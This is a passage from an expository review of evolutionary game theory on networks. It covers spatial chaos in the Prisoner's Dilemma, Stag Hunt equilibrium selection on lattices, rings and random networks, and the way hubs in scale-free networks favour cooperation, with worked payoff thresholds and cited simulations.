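| End of a line of defectors spreads | T > 8/7 | T > 8/7 | T > 9/7 |
| Line of defectors thickens | T > 4/3 | T > 4/3 | T > 3/2 |
| Corner of a block of defectors spreads | T > 8/5 | T > 8/5 | T > 9/5 |
| Straight front of cooperators stops | T > 5/3 | T > 1.27 | T > 2 |

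In *Spatial Games*, Nowak (2006) shows typical patterns for S = 0 without self-play on a lattice of 100 × 100 agents, and most of them fit the first column. At b = 1.10 nearly everyone cooperates, apart from static lines of defectors and a few single defectors that repeatedly grow into blocks of nine and shrink back. At b = 1.15, just past 8/7, the lines start to pulsate at their ends. At b = 1.35, just past 4/3, their width alternates between one and three agents. Cooperators are still the majority at b = 1.55 but a minority at b = 1.65, where the pattern never stops changing. At b = 1.70, past 5/3, a few static clusters of cooperators remain among defectors.

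Roca and colleagues tested the front condition over the whole payoff plane. With eight contacts per agent, they found that the main boundary between full cooperation and full defection is the line T - S = 5/3. The case S = -0.4, T = 1.2 lies just on the cooperative side. The boundary did not move when the starting share of cooperators was one third, one half or two thirds. They explain this by the small clusters in a random start, since a block of 2 × 3 cooperators is enough to grow. A random start on a lattice of 10,000 agents contains on average about 27 such blocks if a third of the agents cooperate and about 310 if half do. With 10% cooperators the average is 0.02, so the result should not hold for that starting share.

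Smaller clusters do not follow the front condition. In a 2 × 2 block, each cooperator earns 3 + 5S, and the defectors next to it earn up to 2T. At S = -0.4, the block can grow only if T is below 0.5. At T = 0.8, its members earn 1 each and their best-paid contacts earn 1.6, so the block disappears in one round. In a 2 × 3 block, the two middle agents have five cooperating contacts each, as on a straight border, and defectors along the long sides copy them.

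The front also depends on an agent's contacts being linked to each other. Segovia-Martin simulated a random network with eight contacts per agent and found that only about 0.1% of agents cooperated at b = 1.55, a value at which most agents on the lattice cooperate. Under imitate-the-best, Roca and colleagues likewise found large differences between lattices and random networks with six or eight contacts, but very similar results with four, where the lattice has no triangles. On a lattice with triangles, a newly converted cooperator is linked to the agent it copied and usually to some of that agent's cooperating contacts, so it starts with a fairly high payoff. On a random network, most of its other contacts may be defectors.

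Irregular borders cause the largest departure from the simple account. At b = 1.65 a straight front still advances, but only about 30% of agents cooperate, because defectors now gain ground at corners. Nowak and May found this behaviour in 1992 in a slightly different version of the model.

### Nowak and May's model

Each of Nowak and May's agents played the weak Prisoner's Dilemma with its eight neighbours and with itself. In *Necessity and Chance*, May calls this self-play reasonable if each "player" is an organised group that holds a territory.

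Self-play adds 1 to the total of every cooperator and nothing to that of a defector. A cooperator in the interior now earns 9, and one on a straight border earns 6. This shifts the thresholds:

- A lone defector earns 8b and spreads if 8b > 9, so b must be above 9/8, or 1.125.
- A defector at the corner of a large block has five cooperating contacts. It earns 5b and converts them if 5b > 9, so b must be above 9/5, or 1.8.
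- A defector on a straight border earns 3b and switches to cooperation if 3b < 6, so b must be below 2.

The first threshold shows that T = 1 is special only when agents do not play against themselves. With self-play, when b is between 1 and 9/8, a defector earns more than its neighbours but cannot convert them.

Total payoffs can only be whole numbers or whole multiples of b, so the lattice's behaviour changes only when b crosses particular fractions. Alfaro and Sanjuán (2023), in *Hamming distance as a measure of spatial chaos in evolutionary games*, repeated the simulation on a lattice of 999 × 999 agents and distinguished 14 regimes, within which small changes in b have no effect. For b below 1.8, large blocks of defectors shrink, leaving a mostly cooperative lattice with isolated defectors or, at higher b, connected lines of them. Above b = 2, clusters of cooperators can no longer grow,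 and defectors dominate.

Between 1.8 and 2, clusters of both kinds grow. In a large square block of defectors surrounded by cooperators, each corner defector converts its five cooperating neighbours. Border defectors away from the corners earn less than the cooperators facing them and switch. After one round, the block has grown at its corners and shrunk along its sides. The new border has more corners, where defectors advance again, and some new straight stretches, where cooperators advance. Clusters of both kinds keep growing, colliding and breaking up, and from almost any start the players never reach an arrangement in which they all keep their strategies.

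The share of cooperators is much steadier than the pattern. It fluctuates around 0.318 for almost all initial shares and arrangements. May derives an estimate from the symmetrical pattern that grows from one defector in a field of cooperators. When the number of rounds t is a power of 2, the pattern is a full square of defectors, 2t + 1 agents wide. During the next t rounds its corners grow and its sides erode, until it is a full square again at about twice the width. After i of these rounds, it contains roughly 4 × 2i × (2t + 1 - 2i) cooperators in an area of (2t + 1 + 2i)². For large t, writing s for i/t, the share of cooperators is

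4s(1 - s) / (1 + s)².

The average of this over s from 0 to 1 is 12 ln 2 - 8, or about 0.318. May calls the approximation crude and does not know why it also fits the irregular patterns that grow from random starts. Part of the agreement may be luck. Without self-play, the thresholds for corners and fronts are 8/5 and 5/3 and the geometry is the same, but Nowak gives a share of about 0.30.

### One changed agent

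Nowak and May called these patterns spatial chaos. In a chaotic system, a tiny change in the starting state eventually makes a large difference, even though the rule contains no chance. Alfaro and Sanjuán measured this by running two copies of the lattice that initially differed in a single agent and counting the sites on which the copies differed. For b between 1.8 and 2, the number of differing sites grew until the two copies were about as different as two random arrangements with the same share of cooperators. For other values of b, it ended at or near zero.

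The difference between the two copies spreads almost as fast as the rule permits. An agent's next choice depends on the 5 × 5 block around it, so a change can move at most two sites per round and needs at least L/2 rounds to cross a lattice L sites wide. Alfaro and Sanjuán measured a time scale of 0.56L rounds. The average share of cooperators was the same in both copies, so an observer could predict how many agents will cooperate a thousand rounds later, but not which ones.

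The symmetrical patterns are a special case of the same process. If the lattice starts with one defector in the centre, the rule preserves the symmetry and produces a changing sequence of figures that May compares to lace doilies and Persian carpets. Nowak and May described them as fractals, with structures that recur as the pattern grows. Alfaro and Sanjuán dispute this. They found that the boundary between cooperators and defectors has a box-counting dimension of 2, which means it fills the plane, and that clusters on a large lattice are all of similar size. The two findings may not conflict, because Alfaro and Sanjuán measured patterns after the lattice had settled into its long-run behaviour, while Nowak illustrates the fractal structure with a pattern that is still growing and has not reached the edge.

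This kind of chaos occurs only in a narrow range of payoffs, because defectors must advance at corners while cooperators advance along straight borders. Without self-play, defectors advance at corners only if T is above 8/5, and cooperators advance along straight borders only if T is below 5/3 + S. Both conditions can hold only if S is above -1/15. With self-play, S must be above -1/5. At S = -0.4, neither version can produce this chaos, and the fluctuations at T = 1.2 come from small pulsating groups. Nowak and May are right that a slightly negative S leaves the behaviour unchanged, but this holds only while S is above these limits.

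### Four contacts

On a lattice where each player has four contacts, the movement of a straight front does not reliably predict whether cooperation will spread. A cooperator on a straight front earns 3 + S and a defector earns T, so cooperators advance whenever T is below 3 + S, which holds throughout the Prisoner's Dilemma square. But if the front has a step, the defector in the notch has two cooperating contacts, earns 2T and switches only if T is below (3 + S)/2. A defector at the tip of a protrusion has three cooperating contacts and can convert cooperators next to the interior if 3T is above 4, the payoff of an interior cooperator.

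With S = 0, these conditions give a range of b from 4/3 to 3/2, exactly the range in which Nowak reports constantly changing patterns on this lattice. Between 3/2 and 2, clusters still expand horizontally and vertically but cannot fill the notches, so the pattern resembles a railway network. *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein, 2002) also derives the lower limit analytically. Below it, for b between 1 and 1.33, defectors coexist with large domains of cooperators.

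Aydogmus (2026), in *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities*, extends the analysis to all four games. The simulations start with 20%, 50% or 80% cooperators and test whether a small change to the lattice grows in the first round and whether the changed and unchanged copies still differ in the long run. The two tests often give different answers. In part of the Stag Hunt, for example, a small change grows at first when half the agents start as cooperators, but the lattice then freezes and the difference disappears. Aydogmus calls this transient chaos. In other places, small changes die out but larger ones lead to lasting chaos.

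The starting share strongly affects the first-round result but hardly affects which payoffs produce lasting chaos. For all three shares, lasting chaos requires T above 4/3, which rules out the Stag Hunt. When T is under 1.6, it must also be below (3 + S)/2. For higher T, a pair of cooperators must instead be able to survive among defectors, which requires a positive S. Within the Prisoner's Dilemma square, these conditions leave only a small triangle along the border with Snowdrift, which covers about 3% of the square and lies above S = -1/3. The case S = -0.4 is again outside. At T = 1.2, a lone defector with four contacts converts all four, but defection spreads no further because each convert earns 3.6, less than the 4 of an interior cooperator. The resulting cross stays frozen, whereas with eight contacts the group of defectors pulsates.

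Having more corners or fewer contacts does not by itself produce chaos. On a lattice with six contacts, Nowak found only fairly static patterns in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A local count suggests that this is because no value of b lets both clusters of defectors and straight fronts of cooperators keep growing. A lone defector grows into a hexagon of seven defectors, whose outer members have three cooperating contacts each, so the hexagon can spread further only above b = 2. Straight fronts of cooperators stop advancing at the same value. Nowak had not found spatial chaos on irregular grids either.

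### The same number of cooperators, different histories

The final share of cooperators may be insensitive to the start in the chaotic range, but the fate of a few cooperators among defectors depends heavily on how they are arranged. Nowak gives several examples for eight contacts, S = 0 and no self-play. For b between 3/2 and 5/3:

| Starting cooperators | What follows |
|---|---|
| One, or several far apart | Gone after one round |
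| Four in a 2 × 2 block | Gone after one round |
| Six in a 2 × 3 block | Spread through the lattice |
| Nine in a 3 × 3 block | Spread, with 21 cooperators after one round |
| Ten in the shape of a "walker" | Move across the lattice without multiplying |

The 3 × 3 block expands from its sides but not diagonally, because a corner cooperator earns only 3 while the defectors near it earn 2b. The result is a 5 × 5 square without its corners. The walker changes shape from one round to the next and returns to its original form in a new place, so a fixed number of cooperators travels through a population of defectors. If two walkers collide, they can produce a cluster that grows and fills much of the lattice. Under the same payoffs and the same rule, ten cooperators can therefore vanish at once, move across the lattice, or convert a large part of the population.

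Nowak finds that the final share of cooperators depends strongly on the starting arrangement in the non-chaotic ranges, below b = 8/5 and above b = 5/3. Between these values, most starts that do not die out lead to about the same share of cooperators, 30%, but never to the same pattern.

### Why the patterns must eventually repeat

The starting arrangement and the rule determine every later arrangement, so none of this fluctuation comes from chance. A finite lattice has only finitely many arrangements, so it must eventually return to an earlier one and then repeat the same sequence. A frozen pattern is a cycle of length one, and the pulsating defector at T = 1.2 has a cycle of length three. *Evolutionary games and spatial periodicity* (Wu, Fu and Wang, 2022) proves that spatial games in which the strategy with the highest payoff always wins must end in a repeating cycle or a fixed state.

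The proof gives no useful limit on how long the cycle takes to begin. A lattice of 100 × 100 agents has 2 to the power 10,000 arrangements, a number with more than 3,000 digits, and Nowak notes that the wait can exceed the lifetime of the universe. Symmetry reduces the number of arrangements, but the 69 × 69 lattice that Nowak uses for one of the kaleidoscopes still has about 10 to the power 190 fully symmetrical ones. In any run that a computer can complete, agents in the chaotic range keep switching without a visible period.

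The argument depends on the rule being deterministic, even when two contacts tie for the highest payoff. The textbook chapter *Spatial chaos in the Prisoner's Dilemma* reproduces Nowak and May's result at b = 1.85 with a program that breaks ties at random, but this makes no difference at that value. A cooperator's total is a whole number of at least 1, because it also plays with itself. A defector's total is either zero or 1.85 times a whole number from 1 to 8, which always leaves a fraction. Ties therefore occur only between agents with the same strategy, so the run is as deterministic as the original. The argument also depends on simultaneous updating, which Huberman and Glance objected to in 1993.

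## Stag Hunts: which uniform state a network selects

In a Stag Hunt, no agent gains by being the first to leave all-cooperate or all-defect, so the payoffs alone do not determine which state a population reaches. With S = -0.4, T = 0.8 and half the agents cooperating at first, the complete network and a large ring under proportional imitation both end in full defection. But the lattice with eight contacts ends in almost full cooperation if agents imitate the best. The difference could come from the lattice, the copying rule or both.

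### Lattices compared with random networks

Roca and colleagues separated the two by running the same games under several copying rules, on lattices and on random networks in which every agent has the same number of contacts (4, 6 or 8). They covered the payoff plane with 1,681 games spaced 0.05 apart and ran each one 100 times with 10,000 agents, half of them cooperating at the start. They averaged the final share of cooperators over each of the four squares. The baseline is the complete network, where the Stag Hunt average from this start is about 0.5.

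Under proportional imitation, random networks raised average cooperation in the Stag Hunt only slightly, and the effect shrank as the number of contacts grew. The lattice with four contacts did little better, but the lattices with six and eight contacts raised cooperation a great deal. Average cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma hardly changed on any of these networks.

Only the lattice with four contacts lacks triangles. With six contacts, clustering is 0.4, almost as high as with eight. To check that triangles were responsible, Roca and colleagues rewired about 1% of a lattice's links at random without changing anyone's number of contacts. This sharply shortens the paths between distant agents but leaves most triangles in place. The final shares of cooperators barely changed, and the population reached them sooner. The result also settles an older disagreement. Cohen, Riolo and Axelrod,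 using four contacts, had found that lattices were no better for cooperation than random networks, while others, using eight, had found that clustering was essential.

### How triangles help a group of cooperators grow

An agent's payoff depends on the share of cooperators among its own contacts. Cooperators earn more than defectors with the same local share when that share is above x_e, the threshold from the complete network, even if the share in the whole population is below x_e. At S = -0.4 and T = 0.8 the threshold is two thirds, so an agent with eight contacts earns more by cooperating only if at least six of them cooperate. In a random start with half the population cooperating, about 14% of such agents have that many cooperating contacts by chance.

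For cooperation to spread from these places, new cooperators must also have enough cooperating contacts. Suppose a cooperator has only one defecting contact, and that contact copies it. The new cooperator is linked to the agent it copied and to any contacts they share, all of which cooperate. If half of its remaining contacts cooperate, its local share is as follows.

| Network | Contacts in common | Local share of cooperators |
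|---|---|---|
| Lattice with eight contacts, agents side by side | 4 | 81% |
| Lattice with eight contacts, agents diagonal | 2 | 69% |
| Lattice with four contacts | 0 | 63% |
| Random network with eight contacts | usually 0 | 56% |

The new cooperator is above the 67% threshold only on the lattice with eight contacts, so it is likely to keep cooperating and win over others only there. The calculation follows a single step and ignores nearby defectors' earnings, so it gives the direction of the effect but not the exact payoffs at which cooperation wins.

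Roca and colleagues show the process in a run with S = -0.65, T = 0.65 and eight contacts. Cooperators with few cooperating contacts disappear first. Those with many grow into compact clusters, which eventually fill the lattice. On the complete network the same start would lead to full defection, because x_e is 0.65. With S = -0.4 and T = 0.8, the threshold is nearly the same, and cooperators on a straight border out-earn the defectors opposite by 1.4, compared with 1.1 in Roca and colleagues' run. Cooperators would therefore probably fill the lattice in this case too.

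Triangles help cooperation only if they overlap across the whole network, as they do on these lattices. Where the overlap ends, new cooperators lose the support of shared contacts. Triangles don't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma under this rule, because when T is above 1, cooperators never earn more than defectors with the same share of cooperating neighbours. In Snowdrift, clustering reduces cooperation, because when cooperators gather, the defectors around them gain even more and the cluster breaks up.

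The starting share of cooperators still matters under proportional imitation. When Roca and colleagues began with one third or two thirds cooperators, the boundary between full cooperation and full defection moved, although cooperation did better on the lattice than on the complete network from every start. They also warn against stopping simulations too early, because clusters grow slowly near this boundary. An earlier study by Hauert stopped after 48 rounds on a lattice of 51 × 51 agents, but Roca and colleagues found that a reliable result there takes well over 1,000 rounds.

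Under imitate-the-best, the lattices with triangles come close to full cooperation over the entire Stag Hunt square. With eight contacts, the limit T - S = 5/3 cuts off only a corner, one eighteenth of the square. With six contacts, the limit is T - S = 2, which touches the square only at that corner. Random networks also favour cooperation under this rule, but less strongly.

### How many contacts a random network needs

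A random network may fail to reach a uniform state. Raducha and San Miguel (2021), in *Coordination and equilibrium selection in games*, first studied this with a game that has two equally good choices, like driving on the left or on the right. Two agents earn 1 each if they match and 0 if they don't. Half the agents began with each choice, all had the same number of contacts, and they updated their choices one at a time.

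Under proportional imitation and best response, populations began to reach a uniform state at four contacts per agent, whether there were 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 agents. With three contacts, both choices survived in separate clusters, even though the network was already well connected. Best response still froze in some runs when the number of contacts was odd, up to 11. Raducha and San Miguel attribute this to local traps in networks where every agent has the same number of contacts. The freezing disappeared on networks where that number varied between agents.

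Imitate-the-best needed far more contacts. With 1,000 agents, the population began to move towards one choice at nine contacts, but some runs froze before everyone agreed even with 60 contacts. In tests with up to 16,000 agents, the critical number of contacts rose roughly with the logarithm of population size.

A rough count suggests why the required number of contacts grows with the logarithm of the population. An agent whose contacts all match its choice earns the maximum, so those contacts normally keep that choice even if all their other contacts disagree. With N agents and k contacts each, a random start contains on average N/2^k such agents. For 1,000 agents, that is about two at k = 9 and one at k = 10. When the population doubles, each agent needs one more contact to keep this average the same. The count is only approximate because agents with nearly all their contacts in agreement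 can also preserve a mixture of choices.

Raducha and San Miguel then studied games where cooperation pays more but defection may be safer. They used random networks with 8, 32, 128 and 999 contacts per agent. Under both proportional imitation and best response, the population settled on the risk-dominant state, with the boundary between cooperation and defection at T = 1 + S for every number of contacts. With S = -0.4, all agents cooperate at T = 0.5 and all defect at T = 0.8. This fits the earlier comparison, since random networks have few triangles and the slight benefit these networks gave cooperation had already faded at eight contacts.

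Under imitate-the-best, networks also settled on full cooperation in some games where defection is risk-dominant. The range of such games was widest on sparse networks and narrower on networks where agents had more contacts. On the complete network the boundary was again T = 1 + S, because copying the top earner there is equivalent to best response.

The number of contacts matters because agents copy the best result around them, which may come from an unusually good position. A few cooperators earn a lot because most of their contacts happen to cooperate, and their neighbours copy them without having equally cooperative contacts. With more contacts, these differences between agents shrink. If half the population cooperates, the share of cooperators among an agent's contacts typically differs from one half by about 18 percentage points with eight contacts, but by only 4 with 128. On a random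 network under imitate-the-best, more contacts therefore make it easier to reach a uniform state but harder to reach full cooperation.

### Best response with occasional mistakes

Economists have studied the choice between the two states by giving every agent a small probability, in each round, of doing the opposite of what its rule prescribes. Enough of these mistakes at once can push the population from one uniform state to the other. As mistakes become very rare, the population usually spends nearly all its time in the state that takes more mistakes to leave. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) surveys the results.

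When everyone meets everyone and plays a best response, the risk-dominant state prevails in the long run. With 100 agents, S = -0.4 and T = 0.8, 34 simultaneous mistakes can turn full cooperation into full defection, while the reverse takes 67. Either event is extremely unlikely, and the wait grows exponentially with population size. In a large population, the starting point can therefore determine behaviour for as long as anyone could observe it.

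Ellison showed in 1993 that a ring selects the same state much faster. Suppose T = 0.8 and all agents on a ring cooperate, each with two contacts. One agent then defects by mistake. Each of its neighbours now has one cooperating and one defecting contact, so would earn 0.6 by cooperating and 0.8 by defecting. If a neighbour revises before the mistaken agent switches back, the two adjacent defectors have no reason to return to cooperation. The agents on either side of them switch next, and defection can spread round the whole ring. A lone cooperator among defectors, by contrast, gives its neighbours no reason to cooperate.

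If each agent has h contacts on either side, h adjacent mistakes can start this spread on a ring of any size. Leaving the risk-dominant state takes at least about one mistake for every h + 1 agents, so Weidenholzer's proof covers every ring with more than (h + 1)² agents. The expected wait until the ring first reaches the risk-dominant state depends on h and on how often agents make mistakes, but not on the number of agents.

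On a lattice with four contacts, the risk-dominant choice also wins, but it may need further mistakes to spread. At T = 0.8, a 2 × 2 block of defectors is stable because half of each member's contacts defect. It does not grow without another mistake, because three quarters of the contacts of an agent beside it cooperate, and cooperating is the better choice above two thirds. If one such agent defects by mistake, the agent next to it along the edge has two defecting contacts and also defects. The block can therefore grow through a series of single mistakes. With S = -0.4 and T above about 0.87, x_e is above three quarters, and one defecting contact is enough to make an agent defect.

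Local contact also makes the prediction less sensitive to how mistakes happen. Weidenholzer gives the example of 101 agents who all meet one another, where it takes 40 mistakes to reach the risk-dominant state and 60 to leave it. If agents are more careful in the better state, so that each mistake there is as unlikely as two in the risk-dominant state, then reaching the risk-dominant state is as unlikely as 80 ordinary mistakes. That is more than the 60 needed to leave it, so the prediction reverses. On a large ring the prediction stays the same, because reaching the risk-dominant state takes a small fixed number of mistakes, and twice that number is still far below the number needed to leave, which grows with the population.

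### When imitation selects the better state

In 2006, Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer replaced best response with imitate-the-best on the same ring and found that the network still selects the risk-dominant state when each agent has only two contacts. At S = -0.4 and T = 0.8, for example, a lone defector survives among cooperators, so mistakes can accumulate one by one. Once two defectors have only two cooperators between them, those cooperators switch too. But two adjacent cooperators among defectors switch to defection, and it takes three adjacent mistakes to create a lasting group of cooperators.

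With more contacts the better state can win. Consider a block of 2h cooperators among defectors, where each agent has h contacts on either side. The two middle cooperators have one defecting contact each and earn 2h - 1 + S, while a defector at the edge of the block earns hT. This defector is also in contact with one of the middle cooperators, so it copies that agent if

2h - 1 + S > hT.

At S = -0.4 and T = 0.8, this fails for h = 1, where the totals are 0.6 and 0.8, but holds for h = 2, where they are 2.6 and 1.6. Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer prove that, for every game of this kind, the efficient state wins on a sufficiently large ring once the neighbourhood exceeds a certain size.

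This seems to contradict the results on random networks, where more contacts made the better state harder to reach. The results probably differ because a ring gains triangles as agents gain contacts. Clustering on the ring rises from zero with two contacts per agent to one half with four. On a large random network, it stays close to zero until agents are connected to a sizeable part of the population.

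In 2008 Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer studied agents that can see the results of others they do not play with. Each agent plays with h neighbours on either side and sees the results of at least one more in each direction. In a block of 2h + 1 cooperators, the central agent plays only with cooperators and earns 2h. A defector earns at most 2hT, which is less because T is below 1. The defectors just outside the block can see the central agent's total, so they switch to cooperation. The agents next to the centre then also earn 2h, so the next defectors switch too, and the block keeps growing.

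At T = 0.8 under imitate-the-best, the ring with two contacts per agent froze with 25% cooperators. If agents instead see two others on each side but still play with only one on each side, any run of three cooperators spreads to the whole ring. The argument for this depends on the game being a Stag Hunt, because above T = 1 a lone defector among cooperators earns more than any cooperator can, and agents who see it may copy it instead.

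Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Farolfi (2021), in *When are efficient conventions selected in networks?*, tested how far these results extend. They ran about 1.12 million simulations of imitate-the-best on rings of 20 to 60 agents. For each simulation of 200,000 rounds, they randomly drew the number of contacts, the range of observation and a mistake rate between 1% and 10%. In their game, the efficient choice was better if more than 58% of an agent's contacts made it. The table gives the time spent in the efficient state as a share of the time spent in either uniform state.

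| Condition | Holds | Does not hold |
|---|---|---|
| Agents observe more people than they play with | 74.7% | 39.0% |
| Population above (2h + 1)² | 93.6% | 51.3% |
| Both | 99.2% | 51.1% |

The percentages in the first row exaggerate the effect of observation, because agents who see beyond their contacts also tend to have fewer contacts. In a regression that controls for the number of contacts, wider observation still helps overall. Once agents see beyond their contacts, though, seeing further brings no added benefit.

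More contacts made the efficient state less likely in these simulations, although the 2006 theorem suggests the opposite. The theorem's proof needs a population above 4h², which on a ring of 60 allows at most three contacts on either side. Most of the simulated agents had many more, so their rings were closer to the complete network. The efficient state was more likely when agents played with only a random part of their contacts in each round. As on sparse random networks, the likely reason is that a few encounters can go unusually well and others then copy what those agents did.

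The starting point still mattered after 200,000 rounds. Networks were in the efficient state 74.0% of the time when more than half the agents began with the efficient choice, and 37.1% of the time when fewer did. The theorems apply when mistakes are extremely rare and time is unlimited, and the starting point has no influence under those conditions.

### Communities and lasting patchworks

Many social networks consist of communities, groups with many links among their members and few to outsiders. In *Evolution of Coordination in Social Networks*, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2010) simulated best response on networks of about 1,000 agents with around six contacts each. They compared random and scale-free networks with a co-authorship network of 1,024 researchers and with artificial networks that imitate friendship networks. In Stag Hunts that began with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors,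 the random and scale-free networks almost always reached a uniform state. On the co-authorship and artificial friendship networks, many runs ended with cooperation in some communities and defection in others.

The threshold x_e gives the condition for such a patchwork. Under best response, a community of cooperators among defectors holds if each member has more than a share x_e of its contacts inside the community. A community of defectors among cooperators needs more than 1 - x_e. With S = -0.4, the requirements are:

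| T | Cooperating community | Defecting community |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | above 44% inside | above 56% inside |
| 0.8 | above 67% inside | above 33% inside |
| 0.99 | above 98% inside | above 2% inside |
| 1.2 | cannot hold | always holds |

As T approaches 1, cooperators can persist only in communities that are almost closed, while defectors need hardly any links to one another to persist. Above T = 1, no community can protect cooperation under best response, not even a fully closed one. The change at T = 1 is again gradual because nearly every cooperating community has already failed by then.

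Mistakes can move a network from a mixed state to a uniform one. When agents in Tomassini and Pestelacci's Stag Hunts made mistakes in 2% of their revisions, the social networks also usually reached a uniform state. A few mistakes inside a community can start the spread of the other choice there when outsiders could not.

Triangles and communities often occur together, but they can have opposite effects on how far a choice spreads. In *Behavioral alignment in social networks*, Xia, McAvoy and Su (2025) counted the frozen states under best response on networks of 30 agents with four contacts on average. In their coordination games, the two uniform states paid the same but one choice was safer. Networks with more triangles had fewer frozen states, and agents switched more often before settling. If two linked agents make the same choice, their common contacts are likely to follow, so one choice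 can spread through the network as long as triangles overlap across it. If the triangles lie inside separate communities, the spread stops at the community's edge.

The number of patchworks can grow quickly even in a simple network. Xia and colleagues link hubs in a chain and give each hub its own contacts, which have no other links. With five such contacts per hub, a hub can keep either choice at T = 0.5 or T = 0.8, whatever its neighbours in the chain do, and its own contacts adopt the same choice. Ten hubs therefore allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, frozen states, of which only two are uniform.

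Most of these states may rarely occur. Xia and colleagues found that, in coordination games started at random on their other networks, the most common outcome was everyone making the safer choice. In games where agents prefer to differ from their contacts, such as Snowdrift, they found that the two choices coexisted and that triangles increased the number of frozen states.

In large populations, patchworks may be harder to avoid. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (Dall'Asta, 2021) analysed random networks whose agents need different shares of their contacts to cooperate before they do so themselves. When agents made rare mistakes, full cooperation was favoured in the long run under a wide range of conditions. Without mistakes, agents using best response could still get stuck in one of many states with little cooperation. The number of these states grows exponentially with the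 population.

For S = -0.4 and a start with half the agents cooperating, the Stag Hunt outcomes differ as follows.

| Network | Rule | T = 0.5 | T = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone meets everyone | imitation or best response | all cooperate | all defect |
| Random, eight or more contacts | proportional imitation or best response | all cooperate | all defect |
| Ring, two contacts | imitate-the-best | frozen, at least 75% cooperate | frozen, 25% cooperate |
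| Same ring, agents also see one step further | imitate-the-best | all cooperate | all cooperate |
| Lattice, eight contacts | imitate-the-best | all cooperate | almost all cooperate |
| Separate communities | best response without mistakes | patchwork possible | patchwork possible |

Whether cooperation spreads depends on the agents at the edge of a group of cooperators. If they weigh only what each choice would earn against their own contacts, the safer choice tends to spread. Cooperation can spread even where defection is safer if these agents can see and copy a cooperator deeper inside the group. Cooperation and defection both persist when neither can spread across the edge, either because too few links cross it or because agents on both sides have a successful neighbour of their own kind to copy.

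## Networks with hubs: how unequal numbers of contacts favour cooperation

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector always earns more than a cooperator if both have the same number of contacts and the same number of cooperating contacts. But a cooperator with more contacts than the defector can earn more. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, compare a cooperator and a defector that have different numbers of contacts but the same number of defecting contacts.

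When T = 1.2, S = -0.4 and each player has two defecting contacts, a cooperator with ten contacts earns 7.2 and a defector with ten earns 9.6. A cooperator with 20 contacts earns 17.2, more than the defector with ten. But a defector with 20 contacts would earn even more, 21.6, so having many contacts favours cooperation only once those contacts start to copy better-paid neighbours.

### Two hubs

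Suppose two hubs, A and B, are connected, and each has 20 followers, agents whose only contact is that hub. A cooperates, B defects, and half of each hub's followers cooperate. Everyone uses proportional imitation, and T = 1.2. The table gives total payoffs for the weak Prisoner's Dilemma (S = 0) and for S = -0.4.

| Stage | Agent | S = 0 | S = -0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A, cooperating | 10 | 5.6 |
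| Start | B, defecting | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| Followers have copied their hubs | A, cooperating | 20 | 19.6 |
| Followers have copied their hubs | B, defecting | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| B has copied A | B, cooperating | 1 | -7 |
| B has copied A | Each follower of B, defecting | 1.2 | 1.2 |

B earns more at first because it exploits both A and ten followers. But both hubs earn more than any follower, so the followers copy them. B loses its income as its followers become defectors, while A's income grows as its followers become cooperators. At S = 0, after one round, A already earns about 13.5 on average and B about 6.9. A could copy B before overtaking it, but this is unlikely because B is only one of A's 21 contacts. The chance that A copies B in the first round is about 0.6% at S = 0 and 1.1% at S = -0.4.

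Once the followers have settled, A has no better-paid contact, and B's only better-paid contact is A. B therefore eventually copies A, after about 28 rounds on average at S = 0 and 38 at S = -0.4.

B's followers do not automatically switch with it. They now earn 1.2 each by exploiting B, which earns only 1 even at S = 0. If B has n defecting followers and m cooperating contacts, including A, the followers start to copy it when

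m + nS > T.

At S = 0, B needs two cooperating contacts. At S = -0.4, each of the 20 followers lowers its payoff by 0.4, so it needs ten. With fewer, B soon copies one of its followers and defects again. In the Stag Hunts with T = 0.5 and T = 0.8, B needs nine. Lowering S from 0 to -0.4 therefore changes the number of cooperating contacts B needs by more (eight) than crossing T = 1 does (one).

Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007), in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, show the whole sequence in a run with S = 0 and T = 1.5. First, contacts around each hub adopted its strategy. Hubs seldom compare themselves with other hubs, so the last defecting hub switched to cooperation only after about 16,000 rounds. Its contacts soon followed, and the share of cooperators rose sharply.

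### Simulations on scale-free networks

Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco reported the effect in *Scale-free networks provide a unifying framework for the emergence of cooperation* (2005). On networks built by Barabási and Albert's method, cooperators became the majority for all the payoffs they tested in the weak Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift. An early reply, *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?*, found that the result depends strongly on how agents update their strategies.

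In 2006, Santos and Pacheco, with Tom Lenaerts, extended the simulations to T between 0 and 2 and S between -1 and 1. They used 10,000 agents, half of them cooperating at the start, with an average of four contacts each. All agents updated simultaneously by proportional imitation, based on total payoffs. For each pair of T and S values, they ran 10,000 rounds, averaged the share of cooperators over the next 1,000, and then averaged the results of 100 runs.

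They compared the complete network with two kinds of scale-free network. In the first, the Barabási–Albert network, the oldest agents have the most contacts and tend to be linked to one another. The second had exactly the same degrees, but they removed this tendency by repeatedly swapping the ends of links at random.

| Game | Everyone meets everyone | Randomised scale-free | Barabási–Albert |
|---|---|---|---|
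| Snowdrift | mixture | cooperators dominate at every T | defectors disappear |
| Stag Hunt | all defect if T is above 1 + S | cooperators survive in more games, partly in mixtures | cooperators eliminate defectors in games that gave mixtures |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | all defect | mixtures over a wider range of payoffs | cooperators survive at lower S |

The results were the same for populations from 100 to 100,000. Networks whose degrees varied only moderately also had more cooperation than the complete network in all three games. That comparison changes both the variation in degree and the number of contacts, because agents on the complete network meet far more others.

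*Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* (Masuda, 2007) isolates the effect of unequal numbers of contacts by comparing two networks, each with 5,000 agents and an average of eight contacts per agent. One was a Barabási–Albert network, which has hubs, and in the other every agent had exactly eight contacts. When each agent's payoffs were added up across its contacts and having contacts carried no cost, the network with hubs had more cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Snowdrift and Stag Hunt games.

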